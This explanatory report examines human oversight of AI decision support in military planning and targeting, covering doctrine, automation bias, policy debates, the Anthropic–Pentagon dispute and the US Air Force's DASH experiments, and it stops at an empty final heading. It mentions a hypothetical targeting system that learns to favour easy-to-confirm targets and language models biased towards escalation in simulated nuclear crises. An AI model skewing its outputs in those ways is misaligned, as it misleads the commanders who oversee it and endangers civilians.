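# Human oversight of military AI decision support: keeping humans in the loop or prohibiting its use

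## What is an AI decision-support system, and what does human oversight of one involve?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets, plans or other choices, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, list possible targets, compare plans and estimate the damage after a strike. The Maven Smart System, for example, is the US military's main AI-enabled system for combining intelligence and managing targets. A person still gives the order to use force, at least formally, and much of the policy debate is about how much control that person has in practice. Under the keep-in-the-loop approach, armed forces keep using AI in planning and targeting while people review its output and decide. Under the prohibition approach, states would ban AI decision support entirely or for specific uses, such as target generation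 or nuclear decisions.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by function. Descriptive systems might mark vehicles in drone video, while predictive ones might forecast where enemy troops will move. Prescriptive systems propose a target, a weapon or a whole plan. One product may do all three. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also caution against the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps its user.

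Older decision-support software followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input, like a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. AI-based systems extract patterns from large sets of data, and people often cannot trace how they get from input to output. Military planning software dates back at least to 1991, when the US military introduced DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to schedule the movement of supplies and personnel for the Gulf War. Large language models, which learn from text and answer in ordinary prose, now let users ask questions about documents in plain language. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a target.

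An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy vehicle attacks it unless something prevents the attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons also operate during the attack itself, while decision support can be used much earlier, when staff look for targets, and again afterwards, when they assess the damage. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, places most current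 deployment before the use of force.

### How armed forces plan and choose targets

Planning starts from a commander's goal. Suppose a division must cross a river by Thursday. The staff, the officers who handle intelligence, operations, supply and law for the commander, first analyse the mission by working out what higher command wants, which forces are available and what the enemy will probably do. Then they write several courses of action, each a complete option for the plan that specifies which forces do what, when and how. One might be a night crossing at the northern bridge, and another might send the division over by ferry in the south while a small force makes a feint at the bridge. The tests in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* include whether the courses of action address all the tasks and whether they differ from each other; without the second test,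 a commander can end up choosing among versions of the same idea.

The staff next wargame each option against the enemy's likely responses. This exposes weak points and produces "branches" (alternatives in case events take another turn) and "sequels" (operations to follow if the first succeeds). The staff compare the options that survive, the commander picks one, and the staff turn it into a plan and orders. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) follows this sequence, as does *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook for junior leaders, with small differences. Software could be used at any of these steps, for example to draft options or to simulate the enemy in the wargame. Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details of such use at the strategic level as of September 2024. Most reported cases were at lower levels, in the conduct of operations and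 in single engagements.

Many of those cases concern the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance, including which kinds of target matter most and who may approve them.
2. Analysts develop targets. They identify an object, work out what it does for the enemy and build a file on it. If the risk of misidentification is high, or civilians may use the object too, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet it. A board or similar body then validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force). Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.
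3. Specialists match weapons to the target and estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property.
4. The commander approves, rejects or modifies the prioritised list.
5. Units plan the attack and carry it out.
6. Staff assess what the attack achieved.

For targets that appear at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours, units run a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means confirming its identity and determining its location. The standards stay the same, though the target's file may contain less information.

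NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* requires a legal assessment before any engagement, even if the target is already on a target list. In armed conflict, this assessment applies international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, including the protection of civilians. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilian ones, take precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that no one may use a numeric process, or rely on a casualty estimate alone, to decide whether a strike goes ahead.

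### An invented case: the river crossing

In this invented case, the division has chosen to cross by ferry. Rocket launchers hidden around a town on the far bank could sink the ferries, so the commander wants the launchers found and destroyed. The sequence of events follows an illustration in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on the risks of these tools.

Drones film the roads, satellites photograph the town, receivers pick up radio traffic, and residents post pictures of army lorries. No team of analysts could review all of this in time. The system marks each object that resembles a launcher and links marks that seem related, such as a lorry, a radio signal and a barn. Before an analyst looks at the screen, developers have determined what the software treats as a launcher, and somebody has set how closely an object must resemble one to be shown.

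A detector with such a threshold can be highly accurate overall and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, and the detector catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It flags 18 launchers and about 100 ordinary vehicles, so about 85 per cent of its alarms are false, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly.

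The system uses radio and satellite data to narrow down the alarms, then presents forty candidates in ranked order, each with a confidence figure, its sources and a first estimate of civilian harm. A barn next to a grain depot ranks first, with a confidence of 0.91. That figure might mean that 91 such barns in 100 hold a launcher, or it might only be a resemblance score. The ranking depends on weights that someone chose earlier, such as how much a threat to the ferries counts relative to certainty of identification. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a system might learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. The analyst could not detect such a skew from the ranking on the screen. The analyst starts at the top, may never reach number 38, and cannot see the two launchers that the detector missed.

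The analyst selects the barn and asks for strike options. The software offers artillery at once, which would put up to six civilians at risk, or an aircraft with a small guided bomb in forty minutes, which would put up to two at risk. The software's settings have determined which weapons to compare, how to weigh delay against civilian risk, and how many people to assume are in the depot at that hour. That last number could come from week-old data. Some choices are missing, such as jamming the launcher crew's radio or watching the barn until the launcher drives clear of the depot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners not to arbitrarily exclude any capability that could produce the desired effect, including non-lethal ones, but a list of two options can exclude most of them without anyone having decided to.

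Then an intercepted message suggests that the launcher is about to leave. The aircraft with the small bomb is too far away, and the one overhead carries a larger bomb. The system produces a revised option with a wider blast, up to five civilians at risk and nine minutes to act. The analyst sends it to the commander and the legal adviser. They are free to refuse, but they are deciding only whether to hit this barn with this bomb now. The option they receive presents as settled that the barn holds a launcher, that it matters more than the other thirty-nine candidates, and that up to five civilians are at risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

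Commanders without AI also decide on information that others have filtered. In US practice, targeting staff condense long target files into short briefs, so filtering alone cannot be the objection to AI decision support. But a commander can ask a staff officer to explain why one target ranks above the rest. And when different people identify the target, rank it and choose the weapon, each has a chance to catch the others' mistakes. If one system merges those steps into a single recommendation, that chance is lost unless somebody deliberately restores it.

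### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

The same equipment can move between these arrangements. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. A crew that watches in auto-fire mode and can still intervene is on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun take the Patriot as evidence that whether a system functions as an autonomous weapon or as decision support depends on its configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements as well as its hardware. They also argue that an operator who passively approves whatever the system recommends has in practice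 turned it into an autonomous weapon. A commander who approved all forty targets without reading them would still meet the definition of a human in the loop, and Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly hold that a human in or on the loop guarantees no particular quality of judgement.

### What a reviewer needs

To judge a recommendation, and not merely pass it on, a reviewer needs information, time, competence, the authority to refuse and a real alternative.

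The person overseeing the system needs more information than the recommendation and its score. In the river example, this would include the drone footage and its date, the sources that disagree, and how often the detector has been wrong in similar towns. US doctrine already accepts this principle for targeting by people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that units plan much better when they receive the reasoning behind their tasks. With machine learning, that reasoning may be unavailable, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists this opacity among the things that erode a decision-maker's ability to apply the law.

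If a two-hour meeting covers forty targets, there are three minutes for each. Blanchard and Bruun describe speed as a main reason armed forces adopt AI decision-support systems, but also as a source of risk, because attacks can follow one another before anyone learns that civilians are present. They also acknowledge that software that sorts raw intelligence gives people more time for harder thinking. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a headquarters uses the time it saves to examine targets more closely or to take on more of them.

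The reviewer has to understand the battlefield, the software and the law. An analyst should know when farmers use the grain depot and that the detector does badly with vehicles under nets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that officers who repeatedly defer to a system will lose the ability to make such assessments alone. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC insisted that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful. It did not object to the tools themselves, and thought they might reduce civilian harm if designed and used well. Human Rights Watch is warier, because international humanitarian law requires qualitative judgements and these systems produce statistical inferences.

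The people overseeing the system need authority to refuse its recommendations in practice as well as in the regulations. An analyst who must justify each rejection to a superior, but never an approval, will approve more easily. If rejecting the recommendation on the barn leaves the ferries exposed and the staff have prepared no alternative, the commander will feel great pressure to approve it. Before the nine minutes begin, the staff must have worked out an alternative, either holding the ferries back or switching to the northern bridge.

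### Trusting a system too much or too little

A reviewer who has all of this can still misjudge how far to rely on the machine. Automation bias is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as when an analyst approves a strike on a milk tanker because the system labelled it a launcher. It can also lead a person to miss something because the system gave no prompt (an error of omission), as when a watch officer overlooks a launcher in plain view on the drone video because no alert sounded.

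Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. For example, after one false alarm, an artillery commander might ignore a correct warning that families are sheltering in a depot. Calibrated trust is relying on a system only as much as its accuracy warrants. An analyst might accept its detections in open desert, where it has tested well, but check every detection in a town, where it has not tested well.

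The artillery commander's mistake could kill as many people as the analyst's, so training officers to distrust the software would be a poor way to correct automation bias. Calibrating their trust requires somebody to know how accurate the system is in the place and against the enemy at hand, which is hard to find out. Blanchard and Bruun note that there are few methods for establishing when and how AI systems fail, and that these systems tend to fail in settings they were not built for. ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* warns that opponents may also tamper with data or deceive the systems outright. A detector that tested well may do much worse once the other side has learned to build decoys.

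## What would each approach allow, require and forbid?

The division at the river could use AI to draft its crossing plans, rank the forty suspected launchers and propose a weapon for the barn. A policy can allow all three uses, attach conditions to them or forbid some of them, and it can set a separate rule for nuclear weapons. Governments and campaigners hold positions across most of this range, though hardly anyone wants to exclude AI from military planning altogether.

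### From adoption to a complete ban

The US government wants its armed forces to adopt AI quickly and their commanders to answer for how they use it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means people can monitor and correct them. The public text does not specify how closely anyone must check a recommendation before acting on it. Under this policy the division could use the software for all three jobs, as long as it obeyed the law and its commander took responsibility.

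Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both find merit in that emphasis on accountability. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memo mostly continues the Biden memorandum it replaced, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the new one. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the memo's main elements into law.

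Rosen and Anderson-Samways would allow the same uses under stricter conditions. For each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, the Pentagon would have to name one accountable person in the chain of command. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The software would have to leave a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would have to review the software itself as a "means or method of warfare". In practice, conditions like these can rule out uses that are nominally allowed. For example, if a careful review of a target takes twenty minutes, commanders can't use a strike option that expires in nine.

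Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign it co-founded, go further and want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. This would rule out the ranked list of launchers and almost certainly the strike options. It would probably allow the crossing plans, since the briefing covers finding, selecting and engaging targets and estimating civilian harm. The detector is a harder case, because if it flags a lorry and an analyst then studies the footage and recognises a launcher, one could argue either way about whether AI was the "basis" of the decision.

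To end the moratorium, states would have to keep unreliable or unlawfully gathered data out of targeting, limit speed and scale to what users can mentally cope with, and make all systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch itself describes machine learning as opaque, so the moratorium could last for many years under a strict reading of "explainable" or end quickly under a loose one.

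A ban could also cover only software that nominates people as targets, and still allow software that nominates objects such as launchers and bridges. Campaigners have made the same distinction for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that dozens of states were interested in a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. Unlike the proposed moratorium, such a treaty would not cover a program that gives an analyst a list of names.

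No state or major campaign appears to propose banning all AI decision support, so a ban on AI in planning as a whole is mostly a theoretical position. The practical disagreement is over using decision support to choose targets. Even the moratorium, the most restrictive of these proposals, concerns targeting, and Human Rights Watch treats logistics, training and maintenance as separate matters. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), but that does not mean those states endorse any limit on software that advises a human commander.

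### The case for keeping people in the loop

The argument for adoption with human review needs four premises:

1. AI improves planning and targeting. Staff who have it use more of their information, decide sooner and make fewer mistakes than they would without it.
2. Adversaries will adopt it whatever one's own side does, so a force that abstains will fight at a disadvantage.
3. People can judge the advice well enough to stop most of the serious mistakes before anyone acts on them.
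4. A force that abstains now may adopt the tools later in a crisis, with untrained staff and untested software, and hand over more control than it would have by starting early.

If all four hold, armed forces should adopt the tools now and have people review the output.

The White House order says that AI enables precise operations that reduce harm to civilians, and accuses competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. US diplomats make a similar case about autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), they repeatedly argue that fixed standards of control would weaken US forces against adversaries who accept no such standards.

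The competitive argument depends heavily on how well the tools work. If AI makes plans worse, an enemy's use of it is no reason to adopt it, unless the plans are only slightly worse and produced so much faster that the enemy could still win. Whether rivals would hold back if one side did is a separate empirical question.

The argument does not require perfect reviewers. Suppose a staff without AI approves 100 targets, 5 of them wrong. With AI, the software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 7, so 3 mistakes get through, fewer than without AI. If the reviewers catch only 4, then 6 get through, which is more than without AI. If the software lets the staff work through 300 proposals with the same error rate, and reviewers again catch 70% of the mistakes, 9 get through. The staff's error rate is then lower than without AI, but more civilians may die because the staff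 approves more targets. An advocate of this approach therefore has to address how many targets a force will attack, as well as how accurately it will choose them.

The prediction that later adoption would be hasty is the hardest premise to test. A British example in the Human Rights Watch briefing gives it some support. The army's ASGARD targeting system, which officials said cuts the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, went from a contract in January 2025 to a prototype in use at a NATO exercise about four months later. A force adopting such a system late, during a war, might move at least as fast and do less testing. But the example also suggests that a force could abstain for a while without falling hopelessly behind. During a moratorium, it could also test software and train officers without using AI on real targets.

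Starting early also doesn't guarantee that a force keeps more control. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the effective scope of human oversight to narrow as the systems become more capable. If they are right, early adopters could hand over as much control as later ones, but more gradually.

### The case for prohibition

The opposing argument needs more premises, since it has to show that better review would not be enough:

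1. The software shapes a decision before the person who formally takes it has seen anything, and often nobody can explain how it reached its output.
2. People who face many recommendations in little time tend to approve them without examining them.
3. The law requires attackers to judge particular circumstances, such as whether expected civilian harm would be excessive, and a statistical output cannot stand in for that judgment.
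4. Armed forces are putting these systems into use before anyone has tested them well enough to know how they will behave.
5. Rules for reviewers will not solve this, because armed forces want the software for its speed and volume, and speed and volume are what overwhelm reviewers.
6. States would keep to a ban, or a force that kept to one alone could bear the cost.

If these hold, states should forbid the tools, at least for choosing targets.

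Human Rights Watch argues for the first four. On testing, it says engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software will behave as specified, but struggle to do this for systems that produce probabilities. They therefore rely on simulations and field trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system can fail. A force that relies on data from one war may also misjudge how the system will perform in another. Human Rights Watch considers withdrawing a bad system after use too late, because the force will already have attacked people without knowing what the system would do.

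An advocate of human review could accept all of this and propose more testing, more time per target and fewer targets. Human Rights Watch leaves room for that response, since its moratorium would end once safeguards exist, which assumes that they are possible. Its requirements overlap with those of Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who also ask for readable reasoning, testing and careful human review. But Human Rights Watch would have armed forces stop using the tools until the safeguards exist, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways would repair the system of oversight during continued use.

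The case for a permanent ban depends on the claim that rules for reviewers will fail. To establish this, supporters of a ban need more than a record of careless review. They would have to show that careful, well-resourced review fails too, or that no armed force will keep it up during a war. People also bomb the wrong buildings without AI, so a ban protects civilians only if targeting without the software does less harm. Human Rights Watch's test, that AI must not lower the standard of civilian protection, likewise requires some measure of what that standard was before.

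Prohibition is much easier to justify for nuclear weapons. One mistake could kill millions, and nobody could learn from it in time for the next decision. A president also does not choose among forty nuclear targets a day, so the software's ability to handle many targets is of little use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that in simulated nuclear crises, advanced language models were markedly biased towards escalation when time was short. The proper scope of a nuclear ban is less obvious, since it could forbid AI only to launch weapons or also to interpret the radar data on which a president would decide.

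### What the United States already requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and legal review.

People inside and outside the Pentagon have often misread the directive. In 2021 a US colonel who worked on defences against drones said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, pointed out that the directive contained no such requirement. An article in Lawfare explains that the directive also bans no type of weapon and only determines when a highly autonomous system needs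 an extra level of review. In War on the Rocks, a former member of the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive recalls that many officials believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while some campaigners seemed to believe there was a secret stockpile of them.

The directive does not cover decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. It applies to an autonomous missile that hunts for launchers but not to a program that puts a launcher at the top of an analyst's list, even if the analyst approves everything on the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to cover such programs.

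Trump's June order gave the Pentagon an occasion to do so by requiring an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and an annual review after that. Press coverage since the deadline does not seem to mention a new text. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, on which officials and experts still disagree. The order also called for a classified annex and for a general policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which could cover decision support separately from the directive.

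Congress has addressed the issue only in part. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Such assessments could show how reliable a targeting model is, but would not themselves limit its use. The act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

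More specific guidance from the Biden administration in 2024 forbade agencies to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" meant that the rule covered advice to the president as well as the launch. Trump's order rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", so the prohibition appears to have lapsed, unless the classified annex or a later policy has restored it.

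### Declarations and talks between states

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the United States and China. It is a political commitment without inspections, and it covers only the decision itself. Either country could still use AI to assess an incoming attack or suggest a response to its leader without contradicting the statement.

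The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in 2023. It is one of the few international texts that clearly cover decision support, because its definition of military AI includes systems that help leaders decide. Under the declaration, states should train users to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and does not forbid any use of AI. Human Rights Watch objects that such declarations refer abstractly to "responsibility" and may obscure states' existing obligations under international law.

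A United Nations General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 on AI in the military domain. The exchanges were open to organisations as well as states and covered far more than autonomous weapons, but they were not treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch used them to press for the moratorium, for states to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force, and for future talks on red lines.

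### "Meaningful human control" or "human judgment"?

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than a decade in a different forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where much of the argument is about wording. At a session in March 2026, over 70 states wanted binding rules requiring "meaningful human control" or, in a longer version, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", from a weapon's design to its use. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

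The Lieber Institute essay gives three American reasons against a binding standard. The first is that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters. The second is that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system that defends a base against drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target) over a city. The third is that too much attention to technical control could distract from the commander's responsibility for the result. Supporters of a binding standard reply that states wrote the laws of war without automated targeting in mind, and that a word like "appropriate" lets each armed force decide how much human judgment is enough.

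Requiring human control is different from requiring human judgment. Control means that a person can limit where the machine operates, stop it, or otherwise intervene. Judgment means thinking through the use of force beforehand, which a person can do well before the weapon acts. A ship's crew that sets a gun to fire at any incoming missile for the next ten minutes has judged the threat, even if the crew has no time to approve each shot.

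With decision support, however, the American phrase about human judgment, taken seriously, would demand more of the analyst than a bare requirement of control. The software at the river fires nothing, so the analyst has complete control over it in the narrow sense but may still exercise no judgment. Human Rights Watch tries to build a demand for judgment into "meaningful human control" by requiring that speed and scale stay within users' cognitive capacities. Neither phrase specifies how many minutes a commander should spend on a target.

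The Lieber Institute essay argues that the flexible US standard can work in short, narrow engagements, where operators can stay focused. Citing Israeli practice in Gaza, it doubts that the standard would work in a long campaign with a heavy flow of AI-generated targets. It warns that the standard could become a formality without minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control of high-risk functions.

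### The November 2026 review conference

At their November 2026 meeting in Geneva, the CCW's 128 member states had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

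The supporters gave way step by step. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though the instrument would no longer necessarily be a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

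The conference gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. States will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law was sufficient. Jurist reports that the presiding Swiss ambassador called the outcome a "significant step forward", and that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold judges that Russia and the United States kept a veto over any later move towards binding rules within the CCW, and that states wanting such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

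A better result would not have settled much about decision support, because the mandate covers only autonomous weapons. Reacting to the outcome, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots included "AI in the targeting cycle" in the technology that needs regulation, but decision support falls outside the mandate unless states accept the argument that passive approval makes a system autonomous in practice.

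### Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits set by a supplier

States have set few binding rules, so the terms on which a company sells its software can become the most specific limits in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to reconstruct a dispute over such terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. The company refused on 26 February.

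On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. The Pentagon also turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. According to the Lieber Institute essay, OpenAI's agreement referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Depending on its exact wording, such a clause may give no more protection than the policy itself, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

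Anthropic's reasons were that AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used the software, and feared that a supplier's restrictions could disable a system mid-operation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's determination by two votes to one. The majority shared the Pentagon's concern, citing the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had reached the opposite decision on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished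 the company for its views on AI safety.

In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company had gone on to request a rehearing. The request still seemed to be open on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

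Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered decision support. When the US air campaign against Iran began on 28 February, two days after the company's refusal, US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System with Claude built in to identify priority targets and help select munitions. A person formally approved the strikes, so this was not autonomous warfare in the contract's sense. The company's terms on targeting were therefore compatible with keeping humans in the loop, and far more permissive than the moratorium Human Rights Watch wants.

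Nguyen separates two questions in the dispute: who controls a system once the armed forces depend on it, and what they may lawfully do with it. The June order settles the first in the government's favour. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, and agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Even people who share Anthropic's worries have a good reason to support that rule, because soldiers and civilians may be in danger if planning software stops during a battle. That argument is much weaker against a company that refuses to sell its product for a certain purpose but keeps no power to switch it off.

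A supplier's limits are a weak substitute for public rules because they cover only one product, the customer can buy another, and voters have no say in them. Horowitz nonetheless asks what the United States gains by cutting itself off from one of the world's leading AI companies. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide what military AI may do, rather than a laboratory or the executive alone.

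## Do AI tools make better military plans than human staff?

Supporters of adoption start from the premise that AI improves planning. Much of the public evidence comes from the US Air Force, which in April 2025 began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, several software companies and an Air Force coding team spend about two weeks building tools for a narrow planning task, and military operators use them in a simulated battle. Most of the operators are air battle managers, who follow the fighting on a screen and direct aircraft. In all three experiments of 2025, the tools were far faster than people, but it is harder to establish whether their plans were also better.

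### DASH-1 and DASH-2

DASH-1 tested software for an early step in managing a battle. When something appears on the screen, the crew must work out which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, are possible, permissible and desirable. US and Canadian crews worked through one scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell "seven-fold" and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the crews used the software second, they had already practised on a similar problem. This could explain part of the gain, but hardly a sevenfold drop in decision time.

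In DASH-2, held that summer, the task was to match weapons to targets. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), the official release, reports that the AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and had accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

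Days later Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiment, gave reporters a more cautious account. Staff had made three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software had made ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the software's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan that relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy. He thought two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks, and expected later versions to make fewer such errors.

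The two accounts of accuracy could both be true. If people and the software each got a fifth of their plans wrong, the software would be on par with people and still produce two bad plans in every ten. But the release gives no error rate for people. Its only figure for validity is that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The accounts differ on quantity, since one gives ten plans against three, or about three times as many, while the other gives thirty times as many. The figures may cover different things, such as one tool's answer to one problem and a whole session's output.

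### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

DASH-3, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. A plan for a bomber to reach a defended target, for example, has to cover the route, refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences. Six companies and the Air Force team took part, with American, British and Canadian operators. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard.

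That compares the best of several tools with people in general. The release gives no scores for the other tools, and if each tool produced only a few plans, the top score could be partly luck. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The Air Force is also developing the tools, and neither the article nor the release mentions outside evaluators or scorers who did not know which plans came from software.

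The operators worked under unfavourable conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them "outside of their comfort zone" and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The operators also used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

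A defender of the result can reply that staff in a real crisis also face unfamiliar problems when they are tired and hurried. The staff in this test also received the same briefing as the software, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. The best tools had a real advantage because they did not forget or misremember parts of it, as people did. However, the company behind the top-scoring tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The minute of planning time presumably leaves out that work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war as the data changed.

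Weather complicates the comparison with DASH-2 because the simulation could not fully represent it. Staff instead announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. A high score in DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake the general described. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output that a model presents as fact), but a plan can fail to account for cloud without containing any.

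A viable plan is also not necessarily a good one. A tool that offers ten versions of the same attack could score 97% and still fail the doctrinal requirement that courses of action differ. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan. One lieutenant, whose trust in the software grew during the event, described some of its output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. The 97% figure describes the software's plans before anyone had worked on them, so it doesn't show how good the final plans are when people choose and revise them, as the keep-in-the-loop approach proposes.

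### The 2026 trials

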